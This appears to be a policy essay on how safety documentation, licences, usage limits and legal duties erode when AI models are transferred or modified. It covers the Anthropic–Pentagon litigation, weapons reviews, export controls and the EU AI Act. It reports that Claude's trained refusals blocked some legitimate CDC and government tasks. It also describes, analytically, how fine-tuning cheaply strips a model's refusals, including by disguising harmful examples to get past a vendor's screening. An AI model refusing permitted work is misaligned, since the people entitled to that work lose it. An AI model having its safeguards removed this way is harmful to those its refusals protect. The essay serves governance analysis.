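Many open-weight models have little safety documentation to copy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Almost all had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) included safety information, but only 106 (21.2%) had a use policy. The safety information was often a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how the model had been tested or when its safeguards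 failed. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

What exists then fades as developers build on one another's work. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, analysed 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face. They started from 1,916 models whose licences restricted their use on ethical grounds, and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification. The share that still showed any such restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

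share remaining after h steps ≈ 0.5^(h ÷ 1.31)

By this formula, about 35% would still show a restriction after two steps and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues also measured the share of models for which an outsider could work out from public information whether restrictions applied. That share fell from 38% after one step to 9% after seven, with some rises in between.

The longest chains of modification matter less than these figures suggest, because few people use the models at the end of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models at least two modifications away from an original. However, much of the loss of safeguards happens at the first modification, and public download counts miss models that companies modify for their own use.

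Other researchers have found the same drift. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covered 1.86 million models, found that licences tended to become more permissive and model cards shorter from one generation to the next. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models into finished applications and found that in 35.5% of cases, the application dropped restrictive terms from the model's licence. Licences written specially for AI models, which often limit how people may use the models, survived in only 0.4% of cases. That figure may exaggerate the loss, since a programmer can put the application's own code under a permissive licence without meaning to cancel the model's terms. But a later user who reads only the application's licence won't learn that the model came with limits.

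Permissive licences allow almost any use but require people to pass on the licence text and a copyright notice, and even these simple obligations often go unmet. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Of the applications built on models that did supply the proper documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice. These licences contain no safety limits, so their loss endangers nobody directly. But developers had little to gain from leaving the notices out, which suggests that carelessness explains much of the pattern.

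Careless failures are easier to fix than deliberate ones. Conventional software packages declare their licences in machine-readable form, and Xu and colleagues found no comparable collapse among Python packages. Their simulations suggest that Hugging Face could get a similar benefit by requiring every uploader to declare a model's terms. Copying the parent model's terms would work less well, because many parent models have none.

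### Can a developer enforce its licence?

A licence that survives may still be hard to enforce. Its legal force usually rests on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports a further argument that the original developer can't sue someone who received the model from an intermediary. Use policies on a separate web page are even harder to enforce, because American courts have often declined to enforce terms that a user had no clear notice of. Chae and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, which has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in the model cards. Most of the models carry a licence that permits any use.

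Meta handles this better with its Llama models, whose licence incorporates the use policy. But Meta, like NSO, can't see what users do, and it lacks NSO's ability to inspect their logs or disconnect them.

Companies will probably comply with licences, because a lawsuit could cost them more than the model is worth to them. An armed force or a criminal group has less to fear from a lawsuit. Some models also have licences with few restrictions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence, so a government can run it on an isolated classified network without negotiating a usage policy.

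### The case for open release

Owners can also modify a model to make it safer. Hospitals fine-tuned Epic's second sepsis model on their own patients' data, and open weights let any owner adapt a model like this without asking the vendor. Tse and colleagues add that outside researchers can inspect an open model directly, that sensitive data can stay on the owner's premises, and that communities can adapt the model to languages that commercial developers neglect. An army or hospital testing a model in a new setting could examine an open one far more thoroughly than a hosted one.

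Gomes also argues that restrictions may move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Most countries can't train a leading model. If they lose access to open ones, they may depend on foreign hosts or turn to suppliers and informal channels with less oversight. The evidence is indirect. Gomes cites the smuggling of restricted computer chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples suggest that people evade bans on things they want, but they don't show that withholding a particular model's weights would lead to more harm.

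Defenders of open release have a stronger argument that fine-tuning can also remove a hosted model's refusals. Many vendors let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the vendor's computers. Toh and Jain, who oppose open release of the most capable models, acknowledge that researchers have stripped a hosted model's safeguards through its fine-tuning service. Vendors can screen the training data, but customers can disguise harmful examples to get past this. A buyer should therefore not assume that a hosted model's safety evidence still applies after fine-tuning.

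Unlike a vendor that has released its model's weights, a host that discovers tampering can delete the altered model and close the account, and the customer has no copy to pass on. The host can also choose not to offer fine-tuning. Gomes is right that closing off downloads leaves part of the weakness in place, but that part is easier to contain.

The value of this advantage depends on how dangerous the model could become. For a weak model, the benefits of openness easily outweigh the loss of control, and Toh and Jain would keep such models open. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risk and act as models improved.

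Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. The company then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a framework that Z.AI helped write, and it doesn't include the partners' findings. Staged release at least lets a developer stop if testers find a serious problem while the weights are still private.

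## Can a vendor's limits survive when the buyer is a government?

A government can put more pressure on a vendor than a private buyer can. It can set terms that every supplier must accept and exclude suppliers from an entire market if they refuse. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, did both in a dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

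### How the dispute developed

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

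Anthropic gave these government users looser terms than its commercial customers. For example, they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always excluded "lethal autonomous warfare", which most press reports call fully autonomous weapons, and "mass surveillance of Americans".

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" wording in every department contract for AI services.

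Around the same time, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, nevertheless wrote that the episode raised concerns about whether the company would disable its software.

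Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on contract language.

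### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to bring two cases.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from the 2011 defence authorisation act | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
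| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |

The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts and found that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He never explained to Congress why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

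Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before excluding it, and by acting mainly to punish the company for criticising the government in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the department to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits, and nobody disputed that it could choose another vendor.

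Much of her reasoning relied on how the department receives the model. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a copy once the department has it. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version.

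The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of that later argument. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and Katsas wrote that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that, according to the opinion, built-in restrictions had also stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks government users requested.

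The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI. The majority thought it was enough that the department had given Anthropic its reasons later in March and considered the company's reply. The two courts therefore disagree about why the government acted, but less about the law, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

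Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 act lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", she thought the word should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its restrictions. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. On the majority's reading, even a refusal that a vendor trains into its model and openly documents could count as a supply chain risk if it stops the model from doing what the department wants.

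On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision too. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 act stands, and Anthropic's win in California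 does not put Claude back into the department's systems.

### What each limit rested on

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes block it, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards were weaker. Its monitor could only record a risk score for each prompt, not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

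Anthropic's two exclusions were part of its usage policy. Lin called that policy "a purely contractual limit" because the company could neither enforce it through the software nor see how the department used the model.

| Limit | What it rests on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Contract | The vendor never learns of a breach, or the buyer demands new terms |
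| Refusals that the vendor trains into the model | The model's behaviour | The model doesn't recognise the forbidden use, or the buyer switches to another model |
| Blocking of harmful requests while the model runs | A safeguard running alongside the model | The vendor supplies a version without it, as with Claude Gov |
| "Any lawful use" | The law alone | The law changes, or officials misread it and nobody challenges them |

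Katsas emphasised the model's behaviour, Lin emphasised the contract, and both described real features of Claude. Training can make a model refuse some requests wherever it runs. But it would be hard to train a model to follow Anthropic's two exclusions, because they depend on facts outside the conversation. For example, a model that ranks vehicles in an aerial photograph can't determine whether an officer will review the ranking before anyone fires.

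Trained refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice in this, but the incident does support the department's concern that a vendor's settings can accidentally interfere with government work.

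Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He was negotiating at the time, so his statement is weak evidence of what those vendors' contracts contained.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. He was not a neutral judge, since he headed a competitor that had just lost the business. Lin's order does not describe how the layer works.

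If the vendor hosts the model, a software layer that can block requests is hard for the buyer to bypass, but it works only for uses it can recognise.

However, hosting is risky for the buyer. A vendor that can block a forbidden use can probably also block a permitted one or withdraw the service, which is what Michael said he feared. Claude Gov gave Anthropic no such power, and the department still excluded it. An armed force is therefore likely to resist hosting, even though it would make a vendor's limits most effective.

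### The vendor's argument

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons has three premises:

1. A developer knows how its model behaves and where it fails.
2. Anthropic's training and testing indicate that Claude can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and mistakes there could be grave.
3. A supplier shouldn't provide a product for a use that it believes is unsafe.

It concludes that the contract should exclude that use. Amodei made this case in an email on 15 January, saying the proposed limits were based on knowledge of the models and were not meant to second-guess how the department conducts operations.

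The claim that Anthropic has special knowledge of Claude is only partly right. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and sees failures across many uses. But the department tests each new version on prompts that imitate its real tasks, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests or see the prompts users later enter. The department may know more than Anthropic about how Claude performs at military work, just as Michigan's doctors learned things about Epic's sepsis model that were not apparent from Epic's own figures.

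Lin's order describes what Anthropic believed about Claude's reliability but gives no error rates, so outsiders can't check whether that belief was correct. This matters less than it seems, because a buyer that wants to use Claude in autonomous weapons would need its own evidence of reliability even if Anthropic had never objected.

The government's own case also supports caution. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that at a July hearing, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that when the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Judges Katsas and Rao called the model "unpredictable" and a "black box", respectively. They meant this as a reason to distrust the vendor, but it is at least as good a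 reason not to let the model attack people without human approval.

The argument about reliability applies less well to surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a claim about how the model behaves. But its broader objection was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgement about law and privacy, on which an AI developer has no special authority. A more reliable model would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the objection to mass surveillance, because it would make the surveillance more effective.

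### The state's argument

The department's argument can also be set out in steps:

1. Officials who answer to voters, Congress and the courts should decide how the country fights, and a company's executives do not answer to them in that way.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes over part of that decision.
3. Armed forces come to depend on the products they use, so a restriction that takes effect during an operation could cost lives.

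On this view, the department should therefore buy AI only on terms that allow every lawful use. Katsas relied on the last premise when he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A critic could reply that accountability is weak for secret operations, since voters and judges may never learn how the military used a model. But that is mainly a reason for stronger oversight by Congress or the courts, and it doesn't show that a company should provide the missing oversight.

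The claim that contract limits give a supplier a veto is more doubtful. If the two sides agree on an exclusion in advance, the department can plan to use something else. Yet Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies, and she noted that Michael was describing an offer to relax one of them. Still, a commander who had to phone a company during an attack would depend on its answer. An exclusion with no exceptions would be stricter but would involve the vendor less in operations.

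The point about the government's dependence on the vendor is stronger. Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months to phase out Claude even while calling Anthropic a danger, which suggests that the department could not replace it immediately. Anthropic could not switch off the copies already in use, but it could decline to supply newer models, and a military that kept an old one would gradually fall behind.

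Even if all three premises are true, they justify the department buying from someone else, but not stopping its contractors from using the refused vendor's products in defence work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the designation but agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objected that a vendor on which military missions depend creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. The department could remove that uncertainty from its own purchases through ordinary procurement. The government argued that ordinary procurement would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Lin found that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules appeared to address it.

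It would probably be better for the state to decide which uses are acceptable, and for the vendor to disclose known failures and the department its test results. "Any lawful use" wording settles which uses are allowed but doesn't require either side to provide evidence about reliability.

### Is a lawful use also a tested one?

"Any lawful use" covers whatever the law permits the buyer to do, which can include uses outside the tested operating conditions, where no one has evidence that the system works. Uses within those conditions can also be unlawful.

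Suppose an army has tested a model on summarising intelligence reports and then uses it to propose targets in a town. The law may allow this if an officer approves each strike, but the tests give almost no evidence of how often the model will mistake a delivery van for a military vehicle. If a police force uses face-matching software exactly as in its trials, but without a warrant that the law requires, the accuracy figures still apply but the search is illegal.

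Some untested uses of an AI system would also be unlawful. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and a commander who does not know how often a system misidentifies targets may be unable to show that the precautions were adequate. But the commander and the army's own lawyers usually judge whether precautions were adequate, and few such cases reach a court. A contract that requires only lawful use therefore relies on the military to treat missing test evidence as a legal problem.

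The standards also change at different times. A new law can alter which uses of the same tool are legal, as in Jordan, and a new model version can invalidate old test results even if the law stays the same.

A contract could combine the two by allowing any lawful use for which the department's own testers have recorded adequate evidence. This would address Anthropic's concern about reliability without giving the company a say in operations, because the department would decide when the evidence was adequate. It would not satisfy Anthropic on surveillance, since an accurate system for mass surveillance could pass every test. The department might object too, because wars create urgent needs for uses that nobody has tested. The contract could allow emergency exceptions if a named official accepted the risk.

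### What changes when the buyer is abroad

A vendor's contractual limits may well be harder to defend against a foreign government than against its own. Anthropic and the department were subject to the same constitution and courts. Anthropic sued on 9 March and had an injunction by 26 March, based partly on its rights to free speech and a fair process. A vendor in a dispute with a foreign defence ministry might have only its contract to rely on, and it would need a court or arbitrator that could hear a claim against a state. Even with the advantages of suing in its own country, Anthropic has so far not kept both its limits and its place in the department's systems.

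A vendor's limits could survive more easily when the buyer has less bargaining power. The American government is an unusually powerful customer for an American company because it can affect the company's business with others. Anthropic estimated that the measures in the California case would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. A small foreign state could not make the same threat, and it might depend on the vendor for updates, as buyers of Turkish drones do. The dispute therefore doesn't show that every government can force a vendor to drop its limits.

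In an export contract, "any lawful use" would normally mean any use that the buyer's own law allows, so the same clause could permit the surveillance of peaceful critics in one country and forbid it in another. Anthropic's exclusion prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, so a foreign government that signed the same terms could monitor its entire population without breaking that clause.

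## Who must test again after a transfer?

A contract that permits "any lawful use" doesn't oblige anyone to check that a system works in its new setting. Some laws do require checks after a transfer, but from different parties. A state that acquires a weapon must review whether using it would be lawful, and the state that exports it may have to assess the risk of abuse. In the European Union (EU), a company that changes a civilian AI system can take over the original maker's duties. Only some of these checks involve testing the system.

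### The buyer's legal review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a member state must legally review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", according to the text on the International Committee of the Red Cross website. A state that buys a finished weapon must therefore review it, just as it would if it had designed the weapon itself.

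Most states have joined the protocol, and ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* notes that some states outside it also conduct reviews. The United States is one of these, and SIPRI (2017) described its procedures along with those of eight other countries. But many members may not carry out the duty in any organised way, since ICRC's *Review of new weapons* reports that only a few countries are known to have formal procedures.

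A buyer can't simply adopt the seller's review. Article 36 requires each state to apply the rules that bind it, and two states may have joined different treaties. For example, a state that has joined the ban on cluster munitions can't rely on the approval of a seller that hasn't. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) also advises a buyer to reach its own conclusion and to get the necessary information from the vendor before committing to the purchase. The seller's file is still useful because it may show how the weapon was tested and where it failed. Türkiye had no duty under Article 36 to review the TB2 drone because it has not joined the protocol, but Burkina Faso has joined and so had to review the drone when buying it.

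Such a review probably would not have prevented the market strikes. A drone with laser-guided bombs can be used lawfully in many circumstances, and an ICRC article on weapon reviews distinguishes between a prohibited weapon and a prohibited way of using a lawful one. That distinction is harder to draw when software selects the targets. Without error rates measured in places like those where the army will fight, lawyers can't determine when such a weapon could be used lawfully.

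It is also unclear when a change requires a new review. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol doesn't define "new", which is a particular problem for AI systems because developers keep updating them. In the ICRC article, Lieutenant Van Hoofstat, a Belgian officer, says a review should cover any weapon not yet in Belgium's arsenal, and any weapon already there if a modification alters its function. On this view, even a drone that another army has flown for twenty years would need a review when Belgium bought it.

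An update that lets a drone attack without an operator's confirmation clearly alters its function. Retraining its recognition software on new images is a harder case, because the software does the same job but may make different mistakes. A reviewer who looks only for a change of function could miss this change, even though the old test results no longer describe the software. Some military AI may also fall outside Article 36. For example, a program that ranks possible targets for an officer might not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

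### What the exporting state must assess

The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to assess each export of the conventional arms it covers. A member can't authorise an export if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed at civilians. If this ban doesn't apply, the member must assess whether the buyer could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. It must also consider measures that might reduce the risk and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

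This assessment mainly concerns how the buyer will behave. For a sale of drones to Burkina Faso, the abuses that Human Rights Watch had recorded since 2017 would have been highly relevant, but the error rate of any recognition software on board might not have come up. The treaty also lets each government decide when a risk is overriding, and governments that want a sale have an incentive to set that threshold high.

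The treaty encourages exporters to reassess an authorisation when they learn something new, but doesn't require it. Its list of covered arms consists of hardware such as combat aircraft, missiles and warships, with related ammunition and parts, and doesn't mention software. If a vendor sent an update that made a delivered drone far more autonomous, the treaty probably wouldn't require a new assessment.

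American policy deals with changed conditions more directly. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers both weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator and less autonomous ones. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ too much for the earlier approval to cover. The department must also watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that require more testing.

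The directive therefore treats a new environment as a possible reason for a new review, even if the weapon hasn't changed. But it applies only to the Department of Defense. It requires foreign sales to go through existing procedures for protecting technology and disclosing information to foreign governments, with the under secretary for policy approving the department's position. It doesn't require anyone to test the weapon in the buyer's conditions. A foreign army that bought an autonomous weapon could therefore move it from desert to towns without the new senior review that the US Army might need for the same move.

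The directive also exempts some defensive systems from senior review, and it doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by laser or systems that aren't weapons. It might not cover a model that proposes targets to an officer, depending on whether the department considers the model part of a weapon system.

These rules may also change soon. As of March 2026, the latest version of the directive dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The article also suggests that the January memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

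### Why export controls fit AI poorly

Governments also control exports through lists of military goods and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Many follow lists agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states. An exporter needs a licence for a listed item, which gives officials a chance to examine the buyer. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains why these lists are difficult to apply to AI.

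An AI model can count as software or technology. Unless a list names it, software generally needs a licence only if someone "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology, meaning information such as blueprints or technical data, needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that makes that item subject to control. States interpret both tests differently, so the same model might need a licence in one country but not in another.

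Brockmann suggests looking at how the model was made. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely meet the "required" test. Training data offer better evidence, because people often select and label them for a specific purpose. If a company labels thousands of aerial images of armoured vehicles and trains a model on them for a particular armed drone, the model probably meets at least one of the two tests. A general image model probably meets neither, even if the buyer plans to fine-tune it for the same drone.

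The tests therefore work best for narrow products and worst for general models, which are also the least likely to have been tested for the buyer's particular use. However, Brockmann warns that stricter rules controlling every transfer of widely useful models and data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

Material "in the public domain" is generally exempt as well. The exemption is meant to protect published science and ordinary retail software, but it can cover a model that anyone can download. A developer might therefore need a licence to sell a specialised model to one foreign army, but not to publish a general model that any army could adapt.

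Governments can also apply "catch-all" controls to unlisted items intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in places under a UN arms embargo. These controls could have applied to a model sent to Libya for use in a weapon. They wouldn't normally apply to a general model sent to Burkina Faso's army, because the UN has no arms embargo on that country.

Even a clear rule is hard to enforce when a model crosses a border as a download or through access to a shared server, rather than in a crate that customs officers can open. Authorities may need specialist audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Brockmann recommends that states publish guidance on the two tests, consider listing sensitive products such as facial recognition, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers. These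 changes would subject more transfers to review, but licensing officers would still decide whether the buyer should have the model, not whether it works in the buyer's conditions.

### When a reseller becomes the legal provider

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to assigning responsibility for retesting. It puts the heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. High-risk systems include many that sort job applicants, identify people from their faces or form part of a medical device. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its intended purpose. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, and monitor the system after sale.

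Under Article 25 of the Act, another company or a user can become the provider in three ways:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, a recruitment firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to show that the chatbot was suitable for ranking people, even if the chatbot had performed well as a writing assistant. This is close to what a safety assurance needs after redeployment, because the new use requires new evidence and a named party has to produce it.

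A modification is "substantial" if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. A police force that lowers the threshold on its face-matching software remains an ordinary user if the new threshold is within the range the provider assessed. But if the threshold is far outside that range and produces many more false matches, the force may have become the provider, perhaps without realising it.

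The new provider needs the old one's test evidence. The Act generally requires the original provider to cooperate, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. But the original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot vendor could put that statement in its terms and leave the recruitment firm to gather the evidence alone. When one company rebrands another's system, the two can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

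The Act doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would cover an army's surveillance software if the army passed it to a civilian police force in the EU, but would stop covering a police system passed to the army for purely military use. The law therefore offers the least help with transfers in which mistakes could be deadliest. It also mainly covers systems that are supplied or used in the EU, or whose output is used there, so a European company that sells face-matching software only to a police force outside the EU may have no duties under it.

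Under the Act's original timetable, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. When the duties of a company that rebrands a high-risk system begin depends on the outcome of that proposal.

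### A threshold that cheap tampering does not reach

Since 2 August 2025, the EU has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If they can't find out how much that was, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a hundred times that for a model in the Act's top risk category.

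An invented example shows how far a cheap change falls below this threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Someone then removes its refusals by training it three times over on 1,000 harmful examples of 500 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens in all. A standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

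The number of weights is the same in both cases, so it cancels out:

compute for the change ÷ original compute = 1.5 million ÷ 15 trillion = 1 ÷ 10 million

The threshold is one third, which is more than three million times the size of this modification. Training on the ten examples that Qi and colleagues used would fall even further below the threshold, and altering a model's internal states while it runs uses no training compute.

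Crossing the threshold might not lead to a safety test either, because only providers of models in the top risk category must evaluate and reduce serious risks. Other providers' main duties are to document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The Commission's approach still has a reasonable purpose, since giving every hobbyist on Hugging Face the paperwork of a large developer would be wasteful. The amount of computing used in training is also easy to measure and is a rough guide to how much new ability the training could add, though not to how much safety it could remove.

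The Act's high-risk rules partly fill this gap because they depend on how a system is used and have no computing threshold. A company that builds a lightly fine-tuned model into a tool for ranking job applicants has a provider's duties, however little computing it used. But a person who strips a model's refusals and publishes the result hasn't necessarily built a high-risk system. A more useful rule might require anyone who distributes a modified model commercially to rerun a short, standard safety test and publish the results. That could catch accidental losses of safety, but someone who removed refusals on purpose would probably ignore it.

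### Can buyers do the testing?

A duty to test is of little use if the buyer lacks the evidence or skills to do it. Goussac and Boulanin's procurement study, which drew on documents, interviews and a closed workshop, identifies obstacles besides commercial secrecy and the opacity of the models. Officials may lack the technical knowledge to question a supplier's claim, and testing a system everywhere an army might use it is expensive. The study doesn't measure how often armed forces obtain a supplier's test results.

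Frequent updates make retesting harder. Some vendors sell AI as a service and release new versions continuously, whereas traditional procurement assumes a finished product that testers can accept once. Representatives of the American companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. At that pace, a buyer whose tests take a year would be approving a version that the vendor had already replaced.

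Many governments are trying to buy faster. The United States launched its Replicator initiative in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous military systems within 18 to 24 months. Ukraine lets military units choose directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. For a country under attack, slow testing also leads to deaths, so it may be reasonable to accept weaker evidence. A later buyer in peacetime would have less reason to accept the same evidence.

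Goussac and Boulanin recommend that buyers settle these matters before they sign. A contract can require the supplier to hand over the documents needed for a legal review and to support further reviews as the software changes. They also want governments to publish the error rates, confidence thresholds and test methods they expect. These measures would help a buyer with enough money and expertise to enforce its contract. A small army that buys second-hand drones may have no contract with the developer and nobody to run the tests, so it would probably need help from an ally or an independent laboratory.

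### How aircraft certificates survive a sale

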